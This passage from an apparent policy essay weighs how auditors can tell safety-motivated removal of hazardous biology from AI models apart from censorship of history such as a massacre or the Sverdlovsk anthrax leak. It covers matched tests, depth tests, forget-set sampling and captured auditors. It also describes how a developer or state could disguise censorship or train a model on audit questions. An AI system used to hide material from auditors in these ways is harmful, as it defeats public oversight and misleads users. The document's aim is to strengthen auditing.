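| Pairs of events | No gap | Massacre missing, similar massacres intact | Sverdlovsk and many other disease outbreaks missing, other accidents mostly intact |
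| Pairs of instructions | Gap for pathogens | No gap | Gap for pathogens |
| Depth test | Knowledge may return | Knowledge may return | Knowledge doesn't return until someone teaches it |
| Scan | Flags biology | Flags the massacre if the auditor tests for it | Finds nothing |
| Preserved original | Knows the biology | Knows about the massacre | No earlier model, but the deleted documents describe the leak |
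| Independent decision | Biologists approved a written request | A ministry asked and nobody independent reviewed it | Biologists approved the filter, but no historian checked it |

The pairs of events best distinguish these cases. They show that the first model kept its history, the second lost a particular massacre, and the third has a wider problem with outbreaks. But the first model is idealised. When Li and colleagues used unlearning on hazardous biology, their model also lost introductory virology, so a real model would probably show some gaps in related history too.

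In the massacre case, the instruction pairs are useful because they test the developer's claim that the removal was for safety. If the model still explains weapons as well as it did before, the removal has not reduced that danger. But a developer could remove bomb-making instructions along with the massacre, and the results on the instruction pairs would then look much like those of honest safety work. The event pairs would still reveal the missing massacre, and the forget set would show that the developer had targeted testimony with no technical content.

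The depth test distinguishes filtering from unlearning, but neither it nor the scan distinguishes safety from censorship. The scan also misses the Sverdlovsk case because the developer changed the training data rather than a trained model.

The preserved original model is more useful when the developer denies making a change. Without it, the company in the massacre case could say that its model never had information about the event. If the original describes the massacre in detail, that is false. The auditor still needs the decision records to find out who wanted the information removed.

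### Accident or concealment?

The Sverdlovsk case is the hardest because a careless filter and a deliberate one can delete the same article. Checking which other events are missing can help an auditor tell them apart. Suppose the auditor tests the model on 20 accidents involving disease and 20 other accidents with similar coverage, and it fails on 12 of the disease accidents and three of the others. If the 15 failures were distributed at random, 12 or more would be in the disease group only about 0.4% of the time. This pattern would point to a filter that damages disease history in general. If Sverdlovsk were the only disease accident missing, carelessness would be a less convincing explanation.

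A censor who knew about the test could delete material on all the outbreaks to hide one. The filter's rules and earlier drafts might reveal this, for example if an engineer had added the city's name at a ministry's request. A careful censor would leave no such record, and the event pairs would then look just like those from an honest mistake.

The developer's response could still help distinguish a mistake from censorship. The basic facts of the leak give no real help to a weapon-maker and are easy to teach, so a developer that removed them by mistake can easily restore them without giving up its protection against hazardous biology. A developer that refuses needs a reason other than biosecurity. A censor might agree to the correction to avoid suspicion, but then the model would regain the history.

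An auditor who can only ask the model questions would see the same gaps but have little evidence of their cause. The auditor would then have grounds to request more access, but not to accuse the developer of censorship.

### Could the list help an attacker?

A published list of removed topics could tell someone who wants to make a weapon what to look for, but a general entry reveals little. Anyone who wanted methods for making viruses more transmissible would already know they were dangerous, and the model's refusals may reveal the subject anyway, as Au and colleagues' automated search showed. The titles of the papers in the forget set would help an attacker much more, so the developer should keep them secret.

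Confidential review can protect those details. Illinois already gives auditors broad access but requires them to follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules (DLA Piper, 2026). An auditor could read the full forget set on the developer's premises, then publicly confirm that it matched the published description.

The auditor also needs a practical way to find history in a very large collection. If a share $q$ of the deleted documents is historical, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of $n$ is

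$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If one deleted document in 1,000 is historical, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one. But if a filter deleted ten million documents and only 40 were about Sverdlovsk, the auditor would have to read roughly 700,000 to have the same chance of finding one. Searching the deleted documents for the names of events would be far quicker. Historians would need to supply the names in several languages, and the auditor should also search for people and places in case an account doesn't use the event's usual name.

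Secrecy should cover only technical detail. If a model can no longer describe the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, the developer can say so without revealing how anyone made or dispersed the spores. Without this limit, a government could call a massacre dangerous knowledge and move it to the confidential part of the list. Private information about survivors or informers may also need protection, but the developer can usually withhold their names without hiding what happened.

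The public still has to trust the auditor. To make that easier, the auditor could publish how many removals it examined, how many it questioned, and how the developer responded. A developer could also give two auditors access and let each publish separately. This would cost more and expose more people to the hazardous material, so it may be worth doing only for removals that involve a documented event.

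### What if the state controls the auditor?

A government that controls both the developer and the auditor can defeat most of the scheme. It can publish a false list, appoint a panel that approves every request, and destroy the original. A certificate from its auditor could even make matters worse, because it might lead people to trust a censored model more.

Researchers outside the country could still run some tests. If the developer has released the weights, they can use matched pairs and depth tests, compare the model with foreign ones, and look for older versions that people saved. If they have the base model, they can also scan for changes. If the model runs only on the company's servers, they may be able to question it from abroad. If the service is available only inside the country, the government may be able to punish the researchers who test it.

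Developers could make capture harder by dividing control before a dispute begins. They could publish the original model's fingerprint, deposit the original in another country, and let auditors under different governments examine it. But a government could forbid the export, and moving the weights would create another chance for theft. Foreign auditors may also want to embarrass the government concerned, so outsiders shouldn't have to take any auditor's word for the result. If the auditors publish half of their questions and the model's answers to them, other people can repeat that part of the test. Keeping the other half secret would make it harder for the developer to train the model on the test.

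This problem can also arise outside authoritarian states. According to DLA Piper, a draft US federal bill would have the government license the organisations that large developers hire to audit them. Licensing could keep out unqualified auditors, but an official who wanted something hidden might threaten to withdraw an auditor's licence. In Illinois, the developer chooses the auditor. The ban on financial interests removes one conflict, but an auditor that hopes to be rehired still has a reason to avoid offending the developer.

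When official checks fail, employees may be the best remaining source, as a junior archivist reportedly was in South Africa. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that Illinois strengthened internal reporting duties. But these laws focus on the safety of advanced models. They may not protect an employee who reports that a filter removes weapons information as intended but has also removed material about a massacre.
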